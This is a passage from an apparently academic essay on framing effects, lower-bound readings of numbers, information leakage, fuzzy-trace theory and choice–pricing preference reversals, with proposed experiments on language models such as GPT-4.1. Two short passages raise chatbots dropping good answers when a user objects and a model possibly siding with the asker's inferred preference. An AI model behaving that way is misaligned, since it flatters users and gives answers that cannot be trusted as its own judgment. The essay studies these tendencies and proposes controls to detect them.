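Kahneman argues that "The choices that people face arise one at a time" and that people generally accept the description they are given. A patient who hears an operation's survival rate will not usually hear its death rate later. Between-subject experiments reproduce this situation, while asking one person both questions gives them an unusual chance to notice that the descriptions are equivalent. Kahneman writes that "Invariance cannot be achieved by a finite mind" and doubts that people could check for equivalent descriptions themselves, since nobody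 recognizes 137 × 24 and 3,288 as the same number without working it out.

One of his examples comes from car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could choose between a policy with a full right to sue and a cheaper policy with a restricted right. In Pennsylvania the default was the full right, and 79% of drivers took it. In New Jersey the default was the restricted right, and 30% of drivers took the full right. Each driver dealt with only one state's form, so none had reason to notice a contradiction. Yet Johnson and Goldstein estimated that Pennsylvania's drivers spent $450 million a year on coverage they would not have bought under New Jersey's default. Changing the default does more than reword the choice, because it also changes what happens to people who do nothing. Still, the example shows that wording and presentation can have large effects on a population even if no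 one contradicts themselves.

The between-subject gap is the right measure for someone deciding how to word a leaflet, but it is less suitable for judging whether a person's attitudes conflict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) make this point in *Moral framing effects within subjects* about moral judgments, which some philosophers consider unreliable because wording affects them. All earlier experiments on moral framing had compared groups, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such comparisons alone can't show how widespread the effects are.

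An experiment by the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, described by Lambdin and Shaffer, shows how comparing groups can mislead. People who rated the size of the number 9 gave it a higher rating than a different group gave 221. Presumably nobody believed that 9 is larger than 221. The first group probably compared 9 with other single-digit numbers, while the second compared 221 with other three-digit numbers. The disease problem is less open to this objection because it asks people to choose between two stated options, but two groups can still give answers that look contradictory even though no one in either group holds contradictory views.

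### Four ways to question a language model

Chandramouli and Gernand's 240 runs with GPT-4.1 were separate conversations, so none could influence another, as in a between-subject experiment. But one model gave all the answers, and in that respect the experiment was more like a within-subject one. The nearest human equivalent would be to ask one student each version 120 times, erasing the student's memory after every answer. With people, researchers use filler tasks and delays as a rough substitute for erasing memory.

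Separate conversations can show how likely a model is to choose the sure option under each wording. Suppose the probability is 0.72 under the gain wording and 0.22 under the loss wording. If an experimenter asks each version once, the model will switch from the sure option to the gamble, as predicted, 0.72 × 0.78, or about 56%, of the time. It will make the opposite switch 0.28 × 0.22, or about 6%, of the time. But two conversations that both use the gain wording will also disagree 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 40%, of the time. One answer per version therefore reveals very little about the effect of wording, so the experimenter needs to run each version many times.

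Enough runs of a single scenario make the bounds that apply to groups of people unnecessary. Pooling scenarios brings back some of the uncertainty. GPT-4.1's sure choices under the loss wording came from four scenarios, so it may have favored the sure plan in one and usually avoided it in the others.

The experimenter could instead ask both versions in turn in one conversation. This is closer to what LeBoeuf and Shafir did, except that the model has an exact record of the first question and its own answer when it reads the second. If its answers match, it may have recognized the problem, or it may just tend to repeat itself. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could add a control version in which the second question gives the model a reason to change its answer. In the storm problem, for example, the sure plan could lose 500 units instead of 400. The experimenter could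 also edit the conversation to include a first answer the model never gave. If the model then sticks to that answer, its consistency comes from the record rather than from a stable leaning towards one plan.

A third procedure puts both versions in a single prompt, like the page that some of Lambdin and Shaffer's students saw. A language model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so each wording can affect its answer to the other. The procedure therefore poorly measures how the model would respond to either version alone. It is better for testing whether the model can tell that the versions are equivalent and will then treat them alike. The experimenter could also ask Frisch's question, whether the two versions deserve the same answer. A good result might still come from familiarity, because the disease problem appears in many books and articles, and even the storm problem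 has the same 600, 200 and one-third chance.

Finally, the experimenter could wait until the model has given inconsistent answers, point this out and ask again. The model might change one answer, defend the difference, or admit the inconsistency and leave both answers as they are. Only this procedure tests whether the model repairs an inconsistency once it has been pointed out. But chatbots can also abandon a good answer when a user objects to it, so the experimenter should sometimes tell the model that its answers conflict when they don't. If it changes them just as readily, it is responding to the criticism and not to the inconsistency.

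GPT-4.1's 62-point gap comes from separate conversations, so it doesn't predict how the model would do on the other three tests. Even a successful repair would normally last only for that conversation, and the full gap would return in the next one.

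## Whether the two wordings say the same thing

All four procedures assume that the gain and loss wordings describe the same choice. A reader who thinks they describe different choices can answer them differently without breaking any rule. Some researchers argue that people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums, in which case the two sure programs have different results. Others argue that people learn something from which wording a speaker chooses.

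### "At least 200"

If someone needs 20 dollars for a taxi and a friend says "I have 20 dollars", the friend may well have 35. Similarly, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. On these readings, Program A saves between 200 and 600 people, while Program C saves at most 200. The gamble still saves 200 on average, because its description gives every outcome and its probability. So it makes sense to choose the sure program under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording. Psychologists call this explanation the lower-bounding hypothesis.

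David Mandel tested this in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014). With the usual wording, 58% of his participants took the sure option when the outcomes were framed as gains and 26% when they were framed as losses, a gap of 32 points. When he added "exactly" to the numbers, the figures were 59% and 43%, and the 16-point gap was not statistically significant. When he added "at least" instead, the gap was larger than with the usual wording. In another experiment, about a war zone, Mandel asked people afterwards how they had understood the number. The framing effect appeared only among the 64% who said they had understood it as "at least".

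But Mandel's groups were small, with about 38 people reading each version. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, point out that the drop from 32 points to 16 was not significant (*p* = 0.29), so his data are also compatible with "exactly" making no difference. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Among his 250 most recent students, 63% chose the sure program under the gain wording and 25% under the loss wording. Mandel published a reply disputing the replication.

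Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) used worked examples to train participants to treat the numbers as exact and to fill in whatever a description left out, so that "200 saved" implied 400 deaths. They quizzed participants on this before and after the disease problem and excluded those who still read the numbers differently. The framing effect remained, so it can occur without people reading "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved", though such readings could still add to it in people who haven't had the training.

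Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, also found the framing effect with the German word for "exactly". Of 52 students who answered both versions, 52% took the sure option under the gain wording and 35% under the loss wording. Claus and Walch question whether Mandel's participants accurately reported how they had read the number, because he asked them right after the choice. Someone who has just picked the sure option to save lives might say "at least 200" to justify it. In an earlier experiment, Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question. In that experiment, 79% of people reported an exact reading, and the framing effect appeared both among them and among the rest.

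Another of their experiments tested whether people go by the range of numbers. Some students read that "at most" 200 people would be saved or "at most" 400 would die, and others read "up to" instead. Both phrases set an upper limit, so they allow fewer than 200 survivors under the gain wording and more than 200 under the loss wording. Anyone who goes by the range should therefore like the sure plan better under the loss wording. Students who read "at most" did like it better under that wording, but those who read "up to" showed the usual framing effect. Since the range was the same, something else about the phrases must have mattered, perhaps that "up to 200 people will be saved" sounds like good news and "at most 200" does not.

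### Describing everyone's fate

Adding "exactly" fixes the number of survivors but leaves out the other 400 people. A description can instead say that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. Even if readers take each number as a minimum, both must be exact, because together they account for all 600 people. In most earlier experiments, the framing effect disappeared when both options were described this completely, but those experiments were typically small.

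DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, systematically examined the ways of describing the two options. Each description can give the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both, which makes nine combinations under each wording and 18 altogether. The standard disease problem uses just two of these, and they don't match because the gain version gives only the good part of the sure option's outcome, while the loss version gives only the bad part. Among 906 online participants and 521 students, they found that much of the framing effect depended on such mismatches, but some of it remained when the descriptions were complete. However, only 97 people read the complete descriptions, and the sure option always came first.

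DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults and varied the order of the options. The sample resembled the census in gender, race, region and income but had too few people without a college education. Each person answered four problems using one of the 18 combinations. The problems concerned 3,000 people threatened by a disease, 24,000 acres of crops in a drought, a $15,000 investment and 7,200 animals in a wildfire. The table gives the percentage of choices for the gamble, first under the gain wording and then under the loss wording.

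| Description of the gamble | Sure option: good part only | Sure option: both parts | Sure option: bad part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good part only | 36.7 / 52.2 | 43.9 / 64.2 | 62.0 / 82.3 |
| Both parts | 23.8 / 25.5 | 25.0 / 34.9 | 35.2 / 47.5 |
| Bad part only | 11.3 / 20.7 | 17.9 / 28.3 | 20.9 / 29.6 |

The standard framing effect is the 23.7-point gap between 23.8% in the middle row and 47.5% at the end of that row. When both options were complete, the gamble's share rose from 25.0% to 34.9%, a gap of 9.9 points, or about two-fifths of the standard one. This smaller gap is based on almost 1,900 choices by 477 people and is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001). People gambled more under the loss wording in all nine cells, and the difference was significant in seven.

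Omitting information from the descriptions often affected choices more than switching between gain and loss wording. Under the gain wording alone, the share of participants choosing the gamble ranged from 11% to 62%. Depending on which conditions they compared, an experimenter could report a framing gap of 71 points or a gap of 41 points in the opposite direction.

Most of this pattern fits a rule in which a description scores +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if only the bad part and 0 if both, and people favor the option with the higher score. Mandel and a colleague, Tombu, had proposed that people respond in this way to how positive an option sounds. But the lower-bounding hypothesis leads to the same scores, because "at least" raises the average result when it applies to survivors and lowers it when it applies to deaths. The table therefore can't show whether people are reading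 the numbers as minimums or reacting to how positive the options sound.

Other evidence favors the second explanation. In DeKay's data, the gamble's description influenced choices almost twice as much as the sure option's, yet Mandel had found that fewer people read the gamble's numbers as minimums. Also, "exactly" and a complete description should both stop people from reading the numbers as minimums. Complete descriptions removed more than half the gap, whereas the gap in Simonsohn's classes was 38 points even with "exactly" in place. The comparison is rough because these studies used different problems and participants, but it suggests that complete descriptions work mainly by putting the good and bad news side by side, and that reading the numbers as minimums is at most a minor cause of the gap.

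Neither explanation predicts the 10 points that remain when everything is spelled out. Nor do the three versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested, which explain framing by people's simplified sense of what the options mean. He suggests that "400 people are not saved" sounds less bad than "no people are saved", and that "200 people do not die" sounds less good than "no people die". The sure option would then seem slightly better under the gain wording and worse under the loss wording, even when each mentions both parts. DeKay added this idea after planning the study, but it also fitted the 2024 data. If he is right, people are responding to differences in tone between sentences that state the same facts, which description invariance forbids.

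### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

A listener can learn different things from two sentences that state the same facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Logical equivalence requires only that each be true whenever the other is.

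Suppose a doctor tells a patient that 20% of people who have a certain treatment die within five years. The doctor could have said that 80% survive. The patient may not know whether 20% is high for this disease, but the choice of words can help her guess. Suppose that half of all treatments have an unusually high death rate, and that doctors quote the death rate for 60% of those treatments but for only 20% of the others. Then, by Bayes' rule,

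$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{doctor quotes deaths}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

If the doctor quotes the survival rate instead, the probability is (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33. A patient who is warier after hearing about deaths is reasoning well, even though the two rates are equivalent. In general, if speakers are more likely to use a phrase when some condition holds, hearing the phrase is evidence that the condition holds.

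Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, accept that whatever follows from one sentence must follow from any equivalent sentence. But they point out that a listener learns both the content of the sentence and the fact that the speaker said it, and "the doctor said that 20% die" is not equivalent to "the doctor said that 80% survive".

The argument works only if speakers choose their words in a regular way, and the same chapter describes experiments in which they did. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. The die had either one black side or five, and the rest were white. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People were more likely to mention black when it came up more often than they would have expected.

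Another experiment found the same regularity in how listeners interpreted the wording. Participants sat before a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one into the other and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to set down the cup that had been full. The pattern also held for quarter-full and three-quarters-full cups, and questionnaires showed that participants didn't know what the experiment was testing.

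This explains well why people rate beef labelled "75% lean" more highly than beef labelled "25% fat". Few shoppers know how lean ground beef usually is, and "75% lean" suggests that this beef is leaner than most. It can also explain a result of Claus and Walch that the lower-bounding hypothesis can't. In their experiment, 92% of students approved more funding for a research team when told that exactly 30 of its last 50 projects had succeeded, but 65% did when told that exactly 20 had failed. "Exactly" rules out other numbers, but the speaker has still chosen whether to mention successes or failures. In a similar experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people asked to describe a team were much more likely to give its success rate if they had read that it was brilliant than if they had read that it was incompetent, although the rate was the same.

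People who are good at picking up implications can be more susceptible to framing, which suggests that framing effects don't simply come from careless reading. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. Among 1,593 people, those who scored higher on a separate test of such implications were more likely to credit the standard group with greater natural skill. People can also stop treating wording as evidence when it becomes unreliable. Leong (2018) reports that when speakers and listeners had competing interests, speakers stopped choosing frames by what was usual and listeners stopped drawing conclusions from the frames.

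Even so, such an inference can lead to a false belief. The participants who read about girls and boys had a report on the test scores of some seven million students, which showed no difference between girls and boys. The word order may have revealed what the writer assumed, but it was not evidence about mathematical ability.

### Does this cover the disease problem?

Sher and McKenzie asked whether the disease problem leaks important information and answered, "we do not know." Readers are already told that 600 people are expected to die, so they can't infer what is usual from the wording, although they can with beef. But they might still infer which program the speaker favors.

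In a preliminary experiment, they gave participants complete descriptions of both programs, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to a committee by filling in blanks and circling "be saved" or "die". Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are evenly divided between the programs, a listener who hears the sure program described with "saved" can infer a 63% chance that the speaker prefers it (0.81 divided by the sum of 0.81 and 0.48). If the listener hears "die" instead, the chance is 27%.

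The wording of the sure program is therefore a clue to the speaker's preference. But nearly all speakers, whichever program they preferred, described the gamble in mixed terms, as a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 will die. The standard problem describes the gamble entirely in terms of saving or entirely in terms of dying, which these speakers seldom did, so it is unclear what a listener should infer from that wording.

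The experiment also tested only speakers. Hints in the wording can explain the framing effect only if readers notice them and have some reason to follow them. A doctor who sounds doubtful about a treatment probably knows something that the patient doesn't. The disease problem, however, presents its figures as exact scientific estimates and gives no sign that its author knows anything more. A reader might still defer to the author's judgment about whether the gamble is worth taking, but that is a weaker reason. An experimenter could test this by telling participants that a coin toss had decided the wording, which should shrink the framing effect if it comes from following hints.

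McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, defend framing effects on grounds beyond leaked information. They argue that people may have no settled ranking of the options, in which case choosing differently under different wordings need not mean choosing badly. They also cite recent findings that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against invariance hardly change their minds. Frisch's students, by contrast, mostly said that the two versions of the disease problem should be treated alike. This counts against the leakage account of that problem but doesn't refute it, because the students may have responded to a hint without realizing it, as the people pouring water did.

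Information leakage is therefore a good defense of many reactions to a single percentage, such as the fat content of beef. It may also be a defense of responses to the disease problem, but the evidence there is only about speakers, not listeners.

### The same two challenges for language models

Language models could also read "saves 200 units" as "saves at least 200". The nearest evidence concerns the word "some". In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. People usually infer this, although the sentence is strictly true even if all boys play. Thinking before answering made 30 of 40 open reasoning models read "some" or "or" more literally. GPT-5 drew the "not all" inference about 21 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. A few models, including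 DeepSeek-V4, became less literal with more thinking.

If thinking affects how models read numbers as it affects how they read "some", most reasoning models should be more likely to read "200" as "at least 200". The lower-bounding hypothesis then predicts that they will show larger framing effects. But gain-loss wording did not affect the reasoning models in the comparison that Chandramouli and Gernand cite. Either models treat numbers differently from "some", which Kou and colleagues did not test, or lower-bound readings don't drive framing effects in models.

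The way models are trained gives a reason to expect that they may also respond to leaked information. They learn to predict text that people wrote, and people's choice of words depends on what they expect and prefer. A model that has learned these connections could use the wording of a prompt as evidence about the person asking. For example, GPT-4.1 might treat "saves 200 units" as a sign that the asker favors the sure plan, and choose that plan for this reason. The experiments on people don't show that any model does this. If one does, its different answers could come from a consistent tendency to agree with the asker, but this wouldn't show that it has its own preference between the plans.

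Researchers could test the argument by asking the model, in separate conversations, which plan the writer of each prompt seems to prefer. If its guesses are the same under both wordings, it is probably not inferring the writer's preference from the wording. They could also state in the prompt that a program chose the wording at random. A model that treats the wording as evidence about the writer should then show a smaller gap between the two wordings, as long as it understands that random wording reveals nothing about what anyone wants.

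## Framing effects as a product of reasoning from gist

DeKay's explanation of the last 10 points implies that framing is partly a matter of tone. Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, instead attributes framing to meaning. It holds that people reduce the options to what seems essential in them, and that this differs between the two wordings of the disease problem.

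### From exact numbers to "some" and "none"

A gist is a simple, qualitative representation of what information means, as opposed to its exact wording and numbers. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, argues that people store both separately and at roughly the same time. Psychologists of language had assumed instead that readers extract the meaning from the words and then discard the words. Soon after reading, people's ability to recognize a sentence was statistically unrelated to whether they wrongly "recognized" a new sentence with the same meaning. The two should have been correlated if gist came from memory of the exact words. They were correlated a week later, when people were relying on gist for both.

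The gist of a number can be more or less precise. A categorical gist shows only whether there is some of a thing or none, and an ordinal gist shows which of two amounts is larger. An exact representation keeps the figures, so people can use it to estimate average results. Most adults rely on the simplest representation that distinguishes the options and use a more precise one only when that fails.

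Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, derives the framing effect from reasoning based on gist. Under the gain wording, people reduce the sure program to "some people will be saved" and the gamble to "some people will be saved or no people will be saved". The sure program's 200 and the gamble's 600 both become "some", and the probabilities become possibilities. Only the gamble can end with nobody saved, and saving some people is better than saving none, so people take the sure program.

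Under the loss wording, the sure program becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no people will die". Only the gamble can end with no deaths, so people choose it. The more precise representations don't favor either program, because the gamble offers a smaller chance of a better result and both programs save 200 people on average. If the gamble could save 630 people instead of 600, its average would rise to 210, and Reyna reports that such changes weaken the preference for the sure program. People therefore seem to process the exact numbers as well as the gist.

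The same steps explain the Allais paradox, a violation of cancellation. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, although this second choice differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of $1 million is replaced with nothing in both options. In the first choice, the options reduce to "some money" and "some money or none". In the second, both reduce to "some money or none", so people move on to the ordinal gist, in which $5 million is more than $1 million.

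### Deleting half of the gamble

Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory make different predictions about what happens when the description of the gamble omits the outcome in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. Prospect theory gives that outcome a value of zero, so it adds nothing whatever its probability, and omitting it should make no difference. In fuzzy-trace theory, that outcome supplies the "none" that produces the framing effect. Without it, people compare "some saved" with "some saved", and the effect should disappear. Omitting the other outcome instead leaves only the contrast between "some" and "none", which should enlarge the effect.

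DeKay reports that earlier experiments typically found both results. DeKay's 18 combinations of descriptions include the same comparisons. In this table, the sure option always has its usual wording, and each percentage is based on 55 to 126 people.

| Description of the gamble | Chose it under gain wording | Chose it under loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
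| Zero outcome deleted | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 points |
| Non-zero outcome deleted | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 points |

The seven-point difference in the opposite direction could easily be due to chance. Deleting the zero outcome is a more informative test than deleting the non-zero one. Almost any theory could explain a larger effect when the non-zero outcome is deleted, because a literal reader who learns only that a gamble has a two-thirds chance of saving no one has no reason to take it. Prospect theory has no rule for what people infer from incomplete descriptions, so its defenders could say that readers filled the gap in some unexpected way, but they would then need to explain why this removed the effect.

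Reyna mentions that framing effects grow when experimenters remove all the numbers from the problems, which is another awkward result for prospect theory. Reyna, Müller and Edelson (2023) report that categorical gists also account for people's eye movements and for how they add money to gambles.

The deletion tests are much worse at distinguishing fuzzy-trace theory from the rule that people favor whichever option sounds more positive. That rule predicts the same results because a gamble without its zero outcome contains only good news under the gain wording and only bad news under the loss wording. DeKay compared the two approaches across all 18 combinations. The best version of fuzzy-trace theory and the simple version of the rule fitted almost equally well when the model also had a separate term for gain or loss wording. Without that term, fuzzy-trace theory fitted better than the simple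 rule, but DeKay's revised rule, which allows for differences in tone, fitted better than either.

### The theory as a formula

Broniatowski and Reyna (2016), in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, turn these steps into a formula. Each of the three representations gets a score, which they call a vote: −1 if it favors the sure option, +1 if it favors the gamble and 0 if it favors neither. If all three have equal weight, then

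$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aV + b)}}$$

where *V* is the sum of the votes, *a* is how strongly the votes affect choices, and *b* is a general taste for risk. Their example is a choice between 180 dollars for certain and a 90% chance of 250 dollars. The categorical gist favors the sure money because the gamble might pay nothing. The ordinal gist is neutral, and the exact representation favors the gamble, which pays 225 dollars on average. The votes cancel out, so only the taste for risk matters. If *b* is 0.25, 56% of people will gamble.

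In the disease problem, only the categorical gist produces a preference, so *V* is −1 under the gain wording and +1 under the loss wording. To match DeKay's 23.8% and 47.5%, *a* must be about 0.53 and *b* about −0.63. In the deletion test that removes the zero outcome, *V* is 0, and the formula with these values gives 35% choosing the gamble under either wording, close to the actual 37% and 30%.

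Without the non-zero outcome, the ordinal gist also favours one option, because saving 200 people for certain involves both more people saved and a higher probability than a two-thirds chance of saving none. *V* is then −2 or +2, and the formula gives 16% and 61%. The actual figures were 11% and 82%, so it gets the direction right but underestimates the change. If the exact representation counted too, as it would for a literal reader, the figures would be 10% and 72%.

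Broniatowski and Reyna fitted their model to 88 pairs of problems from earlier experiments. They let *a* vary only with mathematical ability and experimental design, and *b* only with the type of problem, nationality and age. This version did better than one with separate values for every experiment, after both were penalized for their number of adjustable parameters. *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018) gives a fuller version, which adds that people judge the gists by values stored in long-term memory, such as "saving lives is good".

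### Children, intelligence agents and accountants

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that framing effects will grow with age and experience, because people come to rely more on gist. If the effects came from poor reasoning, they should shrink instead. Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children based their choices on the differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, while the older children treated the different quantities as alike and showed one.

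Experiments with young children often use spinners and toy prizes. A child might receive five toys and then have to give two back. Young children respond to the three toys they end up with, but as they get older, giving back two starts to feel like a loss. Huizenga and colleagues also found no difference between the wordings in the youngest groups and a difference that grew up to adulthood. In a commentary on their results, *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, Reyna (2023) objects that prospect theory could describe this growth only by implying that adults perceive quantities less accurately than children. This objection seems too harsh, since the value function can describe how much people care about each additional life, not how well they perceive numbers. But prospect theory gives no reason to expect the growth, and fuzzy-trace theory predicted it. Among adults,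 age makes little difference, according to a meta-analysis of 18 studies that Kühberger cites.

In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna and three colleagues gave 30 problems in gain and loss versions to American intelligence agents, college students and college graduates. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The graduates fell in between, according to APS's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. But the study included only 36 agents, all from one unnamed federal agency, as Medical Xpress' *Study* (2013) reports, and agents differ from students in many ways besides experience.

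*High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Each person answered one gain problem and one loss problem, one about a disease and the other about business, so that the connection between the two would not be obvious. The instructions stressed that all numbers were exact. Among accountants, 42% gambled under the gain wording and 78% under the loss wording, compared with 30% and 65% of students. The framing gap was about 36 percentage points for accountants and 35 for students. The gap was slightly smaller for the business problem, but the reduction was no greater among accountants than among students.

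Everyone also took the cognitive reflection test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The framing gap was significant at every score on the test.

| Puzzles solved | Students' framing gap | Accountants' framing gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 33 points |
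| 1 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 36 points | 56 points |
| 3 | 44 points | 25 points |

Among students, those who solved more puzzles generally showed a larger effect. The accountants showed no clear trend, and those with perfect scores had the smallest gap, though at 25 points it was still about the usual size. Reyna and colleagues inferred the accountants' numeracy from their profession and from earlier tests of accountants, rather than testing it. Even so, poor arithmetic or a failure to stop and think can't easily explain these results.

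The large framing effect among accountants fits fuzzy-trace theory less neatly than it might seem to. In the 2016 model, people who are not numerate follow the frame, while numerate people choose according to their taste for risk. This suggests the effect should be small among accountants, yet the 2025 paper presents the large effect as what the theory predicts. If the theory can accommodate either result, finding one of them gives it only limited support. The findings from children are stronger evidence, because the theory predicted them in advance and Huizenga and colleagues confirmed them independently.

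### From understanding to having an attitude

If fuzzy-trace theory is right, framing effects might count in favor of the chooser's having attitudes. The argument has three premises:

1. People's choices shift because they compare gists, such as "some saved" with "none saved".
2. People can form these gists only if they grasp what the options mean.
3. If a shift depends on grasping what the options mean, it is evidence of understanding and not of a missing attitude.

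The first premise is probably true of part of the effect. The deletion tests and the findings from children support it. However, the rule about positive and negative descriptions also explains the results of the deletion tests, and the theory does not explain the gap found with complete descriptions.

One objection to the second premise concerns the word "some". In the gamble, "600 people will be saved" becomes "some people will be saved", although 600 is everyone. So "some" must mean "some and possibly all", not "some but not all". The sure program then becomes "some and possibly all will be saved" under the gain wording and "some and possibly all will die" under the loss wording. These are not equivalent, because everyone could survive under the first description but not under the second. If people choose based on these gists, they are not treating one option in two ways, and fuzzy-trace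 theorists can't also hold that people see the options as equivalent and respond irrationally.

Telling people that the numbers are exact, as Reyna and colleagues told the accountants, doesn't answer this objection, because the gist leaves out the numbers anyway. A better reply is that people also store the exact number, so even if the gist leaves open how many people are saved, they don't believe that everyone might be. But then they have all the information needed to see that the two descriptions match, and still choose from a representation that leaves it out. They understand each description fairly well but may miss how the two are related, which description invariance requires them to notice.

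The third premise is the weakest. Someone can understand a problem perfectly and have no settled preference about it, as many people find when they read both sides of a difficult moral question. Fuzzy-trace theory suggests why this would happen in the disease problem. People's stored values are general: saving some people is better than saving none, and no deaths are better than some. Neither value ranks the two programs until the wording brings one of these contrasts to mind. If so, the shift is evidence that people hold these general values and apply them sensibly, but not that they preferred one program before they read the question. The shift also fits Slovic's view that people often construct such preferences when asked.

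### Testing a language model for gist

GPT-4.1's 62-point gap could arise if the model reasoned from "some" and "none", but prospect theory would also predict it, and a habit of picking whatever sounds positive could produce it too. The gamble in the storm problem included both outcomes, so the result can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could run the deletion tests on GPT-4.1 with unfamiliar scenarios and numbers, telling the model that any units not mentioned have the opposite fate. If the model reasons from gist, deleting the zero outcome should eliminate the gap, and deleting the non-zero outcome should widen it.

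Researchers could rule out a reaction to pleasant and unpleasant words by defining two invented verbs in the prompt as "save" and "lose" and using only those verbs in the options. If the gap remained, the model would have to be responding to what the words mean. Researchers could get even better evidence by looking inside the model for a pattern of activity that distinguishes "some" from "none" across many scenarios, then altering it to see whether the choices change.

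The comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik points weakly in the other direction. Gain-loss wording did not affect the reasoning models, whereas accountants and students who did well on a test of reflection still showed large effects. The reasoning models may have calculated that the options had equal averages and then broken the tie the same way each time, or they may have recognized a famous problem. Neither explanation involves gist, though the comparison was not designed to test for it.

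## Preference reversals between choosing and pricing

Unlike framing experiments, which change only how the options are described, preference-reversal experiments change only the question. People choose between two gambles and also price each one separately. Anyone who chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other has violated procedure invariance.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic designed pairs of gambles that often produce this result. Each pair has a P-bet, with a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, with a lower chance of a larger prize. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a male college student discusses the following pair.

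| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |
| $-bet | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |

He chose the P-bet all three times, yet even his lowest bid for the $-bet was higher than his bids for the P-bet. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. But if he acted on them, a trader could sell him the $-bet for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the P-bet, which he prefers, and then buy the P-bet from him for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points.

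Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Participants bid as either buyers or sellers, and some played the bets for real while others earned an hourly wage. People who chose the P-bet often bid more for the $-bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, is rare. In Tversky's example of a 4-dollar and a 40-dollar bet, the percentages imply that at least 38% of people made the usual reversal.

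In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same reversals among gamblers playing with real money on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. These gamblers probably had more reason to take care than students playing for points. The reversals occurred with bets that lose money on average as well as with bets that make money.

### Stronger incentives and tighter controls

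The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) thought the effect might be an artifact of how psychologists ran their experiments. According to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), Grether and Plott initially expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the effect, or at least greatly reduce it.

Sellers usually benefit from asking for more than they would accept, so experimenters need a way to reward honest prices. The standard method, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, is to draw an offer at random after the participant names a minimum selling price. If the offer is higher than that price, the participant sells and receives the full offer. Otherwise, the participant plays the bet. If someone values a bet at 5 dollars but asks for 7, an offer of 8 gives them the same 8 dollars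 they would have received by asking for 5. But if the offer is 6, they keep a bet they value at 5 dollars when they could have sold it for 6. Participants therefore do best by naming their true value.

*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) lists hypothetical payoffs and income effects among the explanations that Grether and Plott tried to eliminate. An income effect would occur if people who had already won some money became more willing to gamble. Paying for only one randomly selected decision prevents this, because winnings don't build up during the session. The reversals persisted, and many later experiments have found them too. Cox and Grether (1996) reduced them, but only by having several people trade in a market instead of asking each person for a price.

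### Circular preferences or faulty prices

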